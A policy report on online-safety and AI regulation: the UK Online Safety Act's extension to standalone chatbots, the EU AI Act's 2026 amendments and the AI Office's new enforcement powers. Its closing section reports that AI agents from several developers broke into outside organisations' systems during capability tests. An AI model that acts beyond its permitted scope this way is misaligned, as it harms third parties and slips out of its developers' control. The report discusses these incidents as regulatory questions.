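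Meanwhile, legislators have strengthened the opt-out right again. A browser can send every website a signal that its user does not want data sold. The cases against Sephora in 2022 and Hertz in 2026 were partly about failing to honor such signals. Until now, people have had to find a browser or extension that sends one. The Opt Me Out Act, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires browsers to offer the signal from January 2027.

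## The UK Online Safety Act: bringing AI chatbots into scope

California's voters left the details of the state's rules on automated decisions to an agency, and the United Kingdom did something similar for online harm. Its Online Safety Act 2023 gives companies open-ended duties to protect their users, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, writes codes on how to meet them. But the duties apply only to certain kinds of service, which exclude some AI chatbots. The government now plans to extend the Act to those chatbots while keeping the existing duties in force.

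### A duty of care for platforms and search engines

The Act mainly covers two kinds of service with links to the UK. User-to-user services, such as social media, forums and dating apps, let people post things that other users can see. Search services are search engines such as Google and Bing. Sites that publish pornography have separate duties to check visitors' ages.

A covered company must assess the risk that people will use its service for illegal activity, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also protect them from some legal content, such as bullying and material that promotes eating disorders. Ofcom's codes of practice set out measures that satisfy these duties. Companies can use other measures if they can justify them. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide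 revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service.

Lawyers call this approach a duty of care. Lorna Woods, a law professor, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant, proposed it for social media, modelling it on the duty of people who run public places to keep visitors reasonably safe. Jeremy Wright, then the responsible minister, adopted it in April 2019 in a White Paper, a statement of planned legislation. A draft bill followed in May 2021, and the Act became law on 26 October 2023, four and a half years after the White Paper.

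Most duties could not begin until Ofcom had written its codes. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the regulator had taken on 450 people and spent a year and a half writing the codes, and that it could not start enforcement without the codes (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). The duties on illegal content began in March 2025 and those on children in July 2025. Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act that October, about two years after the Act became law. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for MPs, gives mid-2027 as the expected date for full implementation, more than eight years after the White Paper.

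### Two chatbots with the same risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the bill was still in Parliament. The bill's definitions dated from earlier years, when legislators worried mostly about what people posted for each other.

Two chatbots of similar risk can have different protections because of how they work, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Suppose two chatbots give a teenager the same encouragement to self-harm. If one searches the live web before it answers, the law treats it as a search service, and its maker has to assess and reduce the risk. If the other writes its reply from its own model and has no feature for sharing replies with other users, its maker has no such duty.

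A company could therefore take its chatbot out of scope by removing web search and sharing, without making it safer. An open-ended duty does not prevent this, because it binds only companies the law covers. EU data protection law avoided this problem through its broad definitions, which let the Italian regulator act against ChatGPT.

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults use them too, and that both groups turn to them for companionship. An Ofcom report published in May had found that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI, and that 11% of those had used it as a friend or someone to talk to. The surveys may not have asked the same question, so the difference between 56% and eight in 10 may not all be growth. The best-known assistants can search the web, so the gap in the Act's coverage probably matters most for companion chatbots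 and image generators.

### The investigation of X and Grok

xAI's chatbot Grok is built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, X users asked it to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and Grok posted the results where anyone could see them. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January.

Ofcom could investigate X because the images appeared on a user-to-user service. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) notes that standalone chatbots, by contrast, do not fit neatly into either of the Act's main categories. Grok also has its own app and website, where a user can generate an image without posting it. DCMS says that Ofcom could not investigate this standalone service in the same way, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* (2026) reports that Ofcom acknowledged it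 lacked sufficient powers over the image tool. The Act therefore protected a woman if someone altered her photograph on X, but not if they altered it in the standalone app and the image stayed there.

xAI restricted the feature after the backlash. The British government also said it would ban apps made for producing such images, as the EU later did by amending the AI Act. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the X investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

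### A power to extend the Act

Officials had started to discuss the gap shortly before the Grok affair. On 10 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, asked members of Parliament to point out any gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). He also argued that existing regulation already covered AI sector by sector. Eight days later, Ofcom published *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), which explains how the Act applies to chatbots.

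In February 2026 the UK government (2026) announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already going through Parliament. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole", DW reported. According to CMS (2026), the amendment gave ministers broad powers to deal with illegal AI-generated content by changing the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, meaning regulations that Parliament can accept or reject but normally cannot rewrite. The amendment did not itself put chatbots under the Act. The bill became law that spring as the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

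DCMS opened a consultation on using the power on 8 December 2026. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking only how to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. The consultation asks which services to include and what they should have to do. It covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists coding tools.

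| Date | Step | Months since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Minister asks for gaps, Ofcom explains the Act's coverage | 0 |
| January 2026 | Ofcom opens its investigation of X | 1 |
| February 2026 | Government announces the amendment | 2 |
| Spring 2026 | Crime and Policing Act becomes law | 3 to 5 |
| December 2026 | Consultation opens | 12 |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes | 13 |
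| Later in 2027 | Ministers put regulations before Parliament | 14 to 24 |

Parliament granted the power within about three months of the announcement, partly because a suitable bill was already on its way. Ministers then took more than half a year to ask the public how to use it. The duty will probably start after the last date in the table, because Parliament has to consider the regulations and companies need time to comply.

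Ofcom may also have to write new measures. The duties listed in Faegre Drinker (2026) include risk assessments, record-keeping, and ways for users to report content and have it removed. Risk assessment is easy to apply to chatbots, but removal is not, because a chatbot writes each new reply for one person, who has usually read it before anyone could take it down. DCMS points out that these conversations are private and can last for hours, so parents and regulators struggle to monitor them.

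The extension is also narrower than the Act because the power concerns illegal content. By itself, it would not require providers of standalone chatbots to protect children from harmful but legal material, such as advice that promotes an eating disorder. Social media companies already have that duty.

The existing duties stayed in force during this process. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Later that month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, was keeping children away from pornography. X has also started sending Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terror content.

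### Children's exposure to harmful content since July 2025

Section 63 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires Ofcom to review how often children encounter harmful content and how badly it affects them, and to report at least every three years. Ofcom published the first report, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), on 22 October, four days before the deadline. It covers the first nine months of the Act's child safety duties. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content, and no new evidence that the effects on them had become more or less severe.

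Ofcom had published detailed figures for a shorter period in May. For *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), researchers surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the duties began, and again in November and December, about four months after they took effect. They gave children aged 11 to 17 a list of types of harmful content, without showing any examples, and asked which they had seen in the past four weeks.

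| Children aged 11 to 17 who said they had seen, in four weeks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed type of harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types, such as pornography or content promoting suicide | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Something inappropriate that left them upset, scared or uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two rows as unchanged and the rise in bullying content as significant. It suggests the fall in the last row may mean children saw less of the worst material. Personal feeds, which a platform's software fills for each user, remained the most common route to harmful content, at 37% before and 35% after.

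The main measure can miss improvement. It counts a child who saw one harmful post in four weeks the same as a child who saw fifty, so platforms could remove most harmful posts and barely change the figure. It also relies on what children remember, and they may recall more incidents once schools and parents talk about the subject.

There was no comparison group either, because the duties applied across the whole country at once. Exposure might have risen or stayed the same without the Act. The two surveys are good evidence that the Act did not produce a large, fast fall in the number of children who see harmful content, but weak evidence about whether it helped at all.

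Companies had also put only some of the protections in place. Among children with social media profiles, the share who said a service had asked them to prove their age rose from 41% to 51%. Of those, the share who had met a check stronger than typing in a date of birth rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. Multiplying these shares suggests that about a tenth of children with profiles had faced such a check before the duties took effect and about a fifth afterwards. The true figures are probably higher, because some platforms estimate age in the background without children noticing.

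Both surveys covered only user-to-user services, where the duties already applied. The results are therefore not evidence about chatbots, and a wider scope would not fix the problem the surveys found. Children most often named TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Snapchat.

### The argument over replacing the Act

On 3 November 2026 a House of Lords committee asked four people who had shaped the Act whether Ofcom's finding meant the Act needed fundamental reform. Three of them defended its basic design, according to the uncorrected transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Wright and Woods both admitted they might be biased.

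Wright said the government had considered and rejected a list of dos and don'ts for platforms because it would go out of date almost as soon as it was finished. This is a common argument for standards over rules. Wright also suggested that steady exposure to harm might not mean the Act is failing, since new harms keep appearing and the Act may only be keeping pace. That could be true, but testing it requires an estimate of how fast the harms are growing.

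But the Act also contains lists. Its scope names particular kinds of service, and the children's duties depend partly on named types of content. Ofcom's October report recommended adding two more types, on body stigma and depression. The duties have lasted better than the scope for the reason Wright gives.

Woods also wanted to keep the duty of care. She said that bringing in something entirely new "disincentivises services from complying with what we have now", and that new rules take time to work. She added that the present regime was hard to judge because the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning.

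Woods gave no example of a company that had held back, but the reasoning is sound. A platform that expects different duties in three years has less reason to build systems for the current ones. This reasoning applies much less to the chatbot extension. Social media companies gain nothing by waiting for it, because their duties stay the same, and the makers of standalone chatbots have no duties under the Act to put off.

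Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, blamed Ofcom's interpretation. Ofcom had told the Lords in writing that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. Collins answered that section 10 of the Act includes a duty to prevent users from encountering such content, and that Parliament had expected companies to look for it rather than wait for complaints. He noted that Canada's new online safety law expressly says companies need not scan proactively. The British Act has no such sentence, which in his view supports his reading.

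If Collins is right, Ofcom could do much more without any amendment. Wright agreed that the Act allows more action than the regulator is prepared to take. Woods had noticed that the codes concentrate on removing illegal content and checking ages, which the Act mentions explicitly. She had expected Ofcom to go further even without "an explicit steer in the legislation". Open-ended duties therefore address new risks only if the regulator is willing to act on them, and a cautious regulator may wait for Parliament to spell out each risk.

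### The November 2026 code amendments

Thirteen days after the hearing, the government put changes to four of Ofcom's codes before Parliament, along with a new code on proactive technology. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, a statement by the online safety minister, describes them. Ofcom recommends that:

- services use hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material, to find child abuse images and terrorist content
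- relevant services also use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has identified before
- services ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content
- services keep illegal content out of children's recommended feeds, including suspected content while they assess it
- services that protect only children's accounts from contact by strangers use highly effective age checks to find those accounts

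The new measures would partly achieve what Collins wanted, because companies would look for some kinds of illegal material before anyone complains. Ofcom first proposed them in June 2025, in a consultation now published as *Online Safety* (2025), so they were not a response to the hearing.

Parliament has 40 days to object. If it does not, Ofcom can issue the codes, which take effect 21 days later. Because of Parliament's Christmas break, they will probably take effect in February 2027, about 20 months after the proposal. The codes do not change the Act's text or scope, but updating them has taken about as long as the government expects the chatbot extension to take. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm.

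### Proposals that need new legislation

Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, set out Ofcom's own requests for Parliament in a letter to the Lords committee in October. Most concern the court orders that cut off a site's income or block it in the UK. Ofcom can apply for one only while a site is breaking its duties. Blocking British visitors ends the breach, so Ofcom cannot get an order even though the owner could easily restore access. Ofcom also cannot get an order just because a company has not paid a fine, and it struggles to collect fines from overseas companies with no British assets. An interim order needs almost as much evidence as a full one.

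Griffiths suggested removing these limits and considering a new power for Ofcom to order temporary action itself in urgent cases. The Communications and Digital Committee notes that critics have called Ofcom "slow" and "reactive", and these changes would address part of that complaint. They would also avoid the problem Woods described, because they would strengthen enforcement without changing companies' duties. Griffiths acknowledged that a power to act before a court has examined the evidence would need strong safeguards.

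Other critics want Parliament to cut the Act back. Woodhouse summarises their view that it threatens free expression, privacy and data security. In the summer of 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal it. Proactive scanning intensifies the dispute because software that looks for unknown illegal images will sometimes flag legal ones.

The government is also legislating beyond the Act. It is working to raise the minimum age for social media to 16, and in September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a law on devices, which the Act does not regulate (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The law would require large technology companies to build protections into phones and tablets meant to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images.

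In June the government had given the industry three months to produce plans. Apple and Google responded with changes that make it harder for children to share such images, but Nandy said the changes did not match the scale of the problem. She also said the government would reassess whether it needed the law if companies solved the problem first. The threat of new legislation seems to have produced some results, whereas Woods expected the prospect of new rules to discourage compliance. The Act does not cover devices, so Apple and Google had no existing duties for phones and tablets that they could put off while they waited.

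## The EU AI Act before enforcement: from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments

The British government needed a new power before it could bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The EU included such powers in its AI Act from the start, but the Commission had made little use of them by late 2026. The largest change to the Act came through a new law, which postponed the heaviest duties before they had applied to anyone and banned a kind of AI omitted from the original text.

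### Four groups of duties

The AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for, and bans some uses outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine bans, including social scoring (rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment) and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the nine have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

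High-risk AI systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, and AI that keeps such a product safe can also be high-risk. For example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants, an Annex III use, has to manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, let a person oversee the software, and make it accurate and secure. For most Annex III uses, the maker certifies all this itself (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*). A maker can also avoid these duties if it decides that its product poses no significant risk, documents the decision and registers the product in a public database.

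Transparency duties apply where people might mistake AI for something else. Chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and makers of image, audio and text generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

The fourth group of duties covers general-purpose AI models, whatever people use them for. All providers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

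### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 set no duties for general-purpose models. It followed EU product law, in which each product has a purpose and the rules depend on how dangerous that purpose is. A model that can write poems, fix software and rank job applicants has no single purpose. Lewis and colleagues explain that legislators had to add new provisions because powerful models of this kind might otherwise have fallen outside enforcement.

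Some governments had seen the need to address general-purpose AI before ChatGPT. The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022 after months of negotiation and six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have let the Commission apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. ChatGPT then turned this side issue into one of the main disputes. In June 2023 Parliament voted for separate duties on "foundation models". That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on every provider of these models and heavier ones on providers whose models took the most computing power to train.

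The Act entered into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal, and the duties on general-purpose models began a year later. Legislators could respond to ChatGPT within about a year because the bill was still open to amendment. Britain's Online Safety Bill was also still open to amendment, but it kept its older categories of service.

### What the Commission can change without a new law

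In its answers to common questions, the European Commission (2025) lists the threshold for systemic risk and the high-risk uses as parts of the Act it can change itself. The Act also provides less formal ways to adapt to new technology.

| Device | What it can change | What it cannot change | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list (Article 7) | Uses within the eight areas | The areas, or the bans | None |
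| Compute threshold (Article 51) | The figure, and added benchmarks | The duties on models above it | Still the 2023 figure in late July |
| Reviews (Article 112) | Nothing directly, as they produce reports | The text of the Act | First yearly report, May 2026 |
| Technical standards | Detail on how to meet high-risk duties | Who has those duties | Unfinished |
| Codes of practice | Detail on how to meet duties on models and on marking AI content | Who has those duties | One code for each subject |

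The first two devices are delegated powers. Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, extend that period by three months, or revoke the power.

Under Article 7, a new high-risk use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission can remove a use only if it no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection, a condition that resembles the one-way clause in California's privacy law. It is unclear when the Commission can start using Article 7. The article sits in the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page gives December 2027 as its starting date, but another article of the Act dates the power from August 2024.

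Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, or calculations. Ten thousand chips that each do 10^15 calculations a second would take about 12 days to reach that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below it. Legislators chose the figure in 2023, when very few models came close. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold is still 10^25 on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026.

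A law with a fixed threshold can therefore come to cover more without being amended, as American bank rules with unadjusted dollar amounts have. If the Commission does not change the threshold, duties meant for the few most advanced models will apply to many ordinary ones. Raposo adds that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses the threshold. This mattered less when only their models came near it.

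Codes of practice are voluntary. The code for general-purpose models dates from July 2025, and providers who sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions a second code, on marking AI-generated content. The Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU until the 2026 amendment removed that power, on the ground that the codes have limited legal effect.

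The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out a fixed calendar for the review duties. Each year the Commission must consider whether to change the bans and the high-risk list. By August 2028 it must report on the eight areas and the transparency duties, and by August 2029 on the whole Act. The yearly review does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, although the Commission can propose amendments at any time.

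### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. Officials consulted member states, collected 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and went through 3,791 incidents in an OECD database. They set aside almost half of the incidents because they fell outside the Act or other EU law already covered them, and looked closely at about 30%. These shares are rough because the database relies mostly on press reports. The incident data also ran only to May 2025, a year before publication.

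Most member states saw no reason to change either list. Few of the rules had applied for long, and nobody had enforced any of them. The Commission agreed and left the high-risk list unchanged, but it marked several uses for monitoring, including therapy and companion chatbots, which mostly fall outside the current list. These chatbots don't obviously fit any of the eight areas, so the Commission would probably need legislation to make them high-risk. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware, and the Commission replied that other EU law seemed to cover the danger.

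The Commission said it could properly judge the high-risk list only after companies and regulators had experience with the rules. Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 therefore delays the evidence for revising the list.

The review did find one gap. The existing bans deal with systems that manipulate or exploit the people they harm, so they did not cover AI that makes images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. By then, legislators were already adding a ban on such AI.

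### Late standards and the case for delay

The high-risk duties are general. For example, they require an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, with a deadline of April 2025. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it meets the duty unless someone shows otherwise. Without an approved standard, the maker of the hiring software has to decide for itself what accuracy is appropriate, defend that choice to a regulator, and perhaps redo the work when a standard appears.

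CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and Raposo reported in September 2026 that they were still working on the standards. Lewis and colleagues describe standard-setting as slow, highly technical work that mostly large multinational companies have the resources to join. The standards also have to suit sectors as different as healthcare and policing.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission accepted much of their argument about standards and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, alongside proposals to amend the GDPR. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that some experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from a law barely a year old. The preamble to the final law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of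 the EU, 2026), justifies the delay on the grounds that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more expensive than legislators expected, and that the extra cost was too high to justify keeping the original date.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli questions how much of this was about standards. Companies can show compliance in other ways, so the Act could legally have applied without standards. But it could not work without national authorities to enforce it, and many governments had not set these up. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also due by February 2026, and it was still writing them in May.

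Starting the duties in August 2026 would therefore have been especially hard on small companies, and some delay was reasonable. But governments that had been slow to appoint the authorities responsible for enforcement took part, through the Council, in postponing the duties. The companies that had to comply were not the main cause of the delay.

### From proposal to force in eight months

The Commission proposed that high-risk duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products, with a final deadline in either case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that Parliament and the Council both rejected this and chose fixed dates. They adopted the Commission's final deadlines, which gave companies certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed. If the Commission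 had confirmed readiness in January 2027, its version would have started the Annex III duties that July instead of in December.

Parliament and the Council settled their positions in March 2026. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal due in late April was delayed because they disagreed about AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

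| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI content, for generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |

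The high-risk duties had never applied, so the delay took away no existing protection, but people will wait 16 months longer for the protection legislators had promised them, or 12 months longer for AI in regulated products. The Annex III duties will start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

For some products the loss could last much longer. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Under the original date, a company that first sold its hiring software in October 2027 would have had to comply. Now it can keep selling the same design indefinitely without complying. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption, but regulators will have to decide which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design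 does not change.

### The ban on sexual images without consent

The Commission's proposal contained no new ban, but the Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, after the Grok affair. The final text bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

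The maker of an AI system breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if people can reliably get such material from it without significant technical changes and the maker has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The maker of a general image generator therefore has to install filters, respond to reports of misuse and deal with known ways around the filters. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to produce such material, so an accidental result does not count.

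The ban on images of adults covers only realistic pictures that show intimate parts or sexual activity, so it leaves out photographs altered to put a woman in a bikini. Many of the requests to Grok were for such images. The Commission's AI Office will apply the ban to Grok, because the amendment gave the office sole authority over chatbots and other systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

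The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, 378 days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus and 251 days after Parliament adopted its first version of the text on 26 March. The risk was already visible more than 16 months before the ban applied, when some respondents to the Commission's consultation in June and July 2025 complained about AI-generated nude images. Legislators already had a bill open, as the British government did for its chatbot power, and the delay might have been longer without one.

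### Rights groups and Raposo on the result

Nine rights organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, argue in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* that the amendment should never have happened. Employers, police forces and public services already use high-risk AI, so a later date leaves people without safeguards for longer. The organisations also warn that if a law can change before it applies, powerful companies will use that time as a second chance to weaken it.

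Their warning about a second chance is persuasive, because companies asked for a pause and got one for the high-risk duties. But legislators rejected parts of the proposal that would have weakened the Act. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration from companies that decide their own product is not high-risk. AlgorithmWatch points out that those companies could then have avoided the duties with almost no public trace. The final law keeps registration but requires less information. The Commission also wanted to drop the duty on companies to train their staff in AI. Parliament kept a weaker version, under which companies must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level.

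The groups also object to moving AI in machinery from the AI Act's high-risk rules to the EU's machinery law. They fear that a law about physical safety will miss effects such as monitoring and pressure to work faster. The Commission must copy most of the AI Act's requirements for makers into machinery law by August 2028, but not the duties on companies that use the machines. Software that monitors workers or assigns tasks according to their behaviour should still count as high-risk under the employment part of Annex III, which partly addresses their concern.

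Critics of the amendment disagree about the new ban. The rights groups accept that the harm is severe but call the ban a distraction from the delays. They also complain that legislators inserted it into a supposedly technical file when the Act already had a review procedure for bans. But that procedure only produces a report, so a new ban would still have needed legislation. The Good Lobby, a campaign group that also criticises the amendment, praises the ban for addressing a concrete and growing harm.

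Raposo also thinks it is a good rule, and would have liked the rest of the Omnibus to fix specific problems in the same way. She argues that the Act's main faults are in its design. Makers may still lack usable standards when the new dates arrive, and too few of the bodies that certify products are qualified to assess them under several EU laws at once. She also does not think that such complicated rules protect people's rights, because they favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time.

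Her verdict that Brussels only bought time is a little too harsh, because the Omnibus does require some fixes. By August 2027 the Commission must identify where the AI Act duplicates product laws, limit the overlapping duties without lowering the level of protection, and publish guidance on combining the two sets of requirements. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The Omnibus sets no deadline for the technical standards.

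## The EU AI Act in force: AI models that cause harm during testing

The 2026 amendments did not delay the rules for general-purpose AI models, which companies have had to follow since August 2025. But for the first year, Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. This was an awkward start for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on sale, and the harm had come from testing.

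### What the AI Office can now do

The office normally starts by asking for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request sets a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.

If the answers are not enough, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the source code, the servers that host the model, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and every kind of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch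 off logging so that the company cannot see how the evaluators tested its model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about the risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

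The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

All this could take many months, so the July regulation includes a faster route. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

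The AI Office has few people for this work. In mid-2026 it had more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that matter most here, which handle regulation and compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to these units during 2027, bringing the total to roughly 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Ofcom took on 450 people for the Online Safety Act, although it oversees many more companies. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts,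 who can alert it to systemic risks.

### The 2026 incidents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, usually with access to other software. Before release, developers test what their agents can do, including how well they can attack computer systems. These tests should not affect anyone else's property, but in 2026, agents from three companies reached real organisations during testing.

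| Developer | What its models reached | When | Main duty in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a public library of software packages | Happened in May | Reporting serious incidents |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data | Disclosed in July | Assessing and reducing risk |
| Anthropic | Three outside organisations | Disclosed by the end of July | Assessing and reducing risk |
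| OpenAI | A German website | Reported in early September | Assessing and reducing risk |
| Google | Three companies | Disclosed in September | Assessing and reducing risk |

The clearest apparent breach of the Act was of its reporting duty. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report about the May incident. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital spokesman, confirmed in AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) that OpenAI did report the takeover of the German website. He added that the Commission had "seen many losses of control recently".

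The other duty, to assess risks, is harder to apply because the Act does not say how good an assessment has to be. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's work told Bloomberg the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the company would have breached the duty through what its staff did or failed to do before the test, and the agent's behaviour would be evidence of that breach.

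The dates also make fines harder to impose. The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents and Anthropic's disclosure all came before 2 August. The duties already applied then, but the power to fine did not, and EU penalties do not normally apply to earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after that date, such as a company still not filing a report or not fixing a known weakness.

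### Whether the Act covers a model before release

The AI Act follows the structure of EU product law. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, the rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, and a provider is defined partly by placing a model on the market. Article 2(8), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts any research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses for research or prototyping before release.

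On these provisions alone, a model that escapes from a test before anyone can buy it seems to fall outside the Act. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers made this argument in October. Gianmarco Gori, who studies law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on this. Gori described the Act as "product legislation" and said that using the office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

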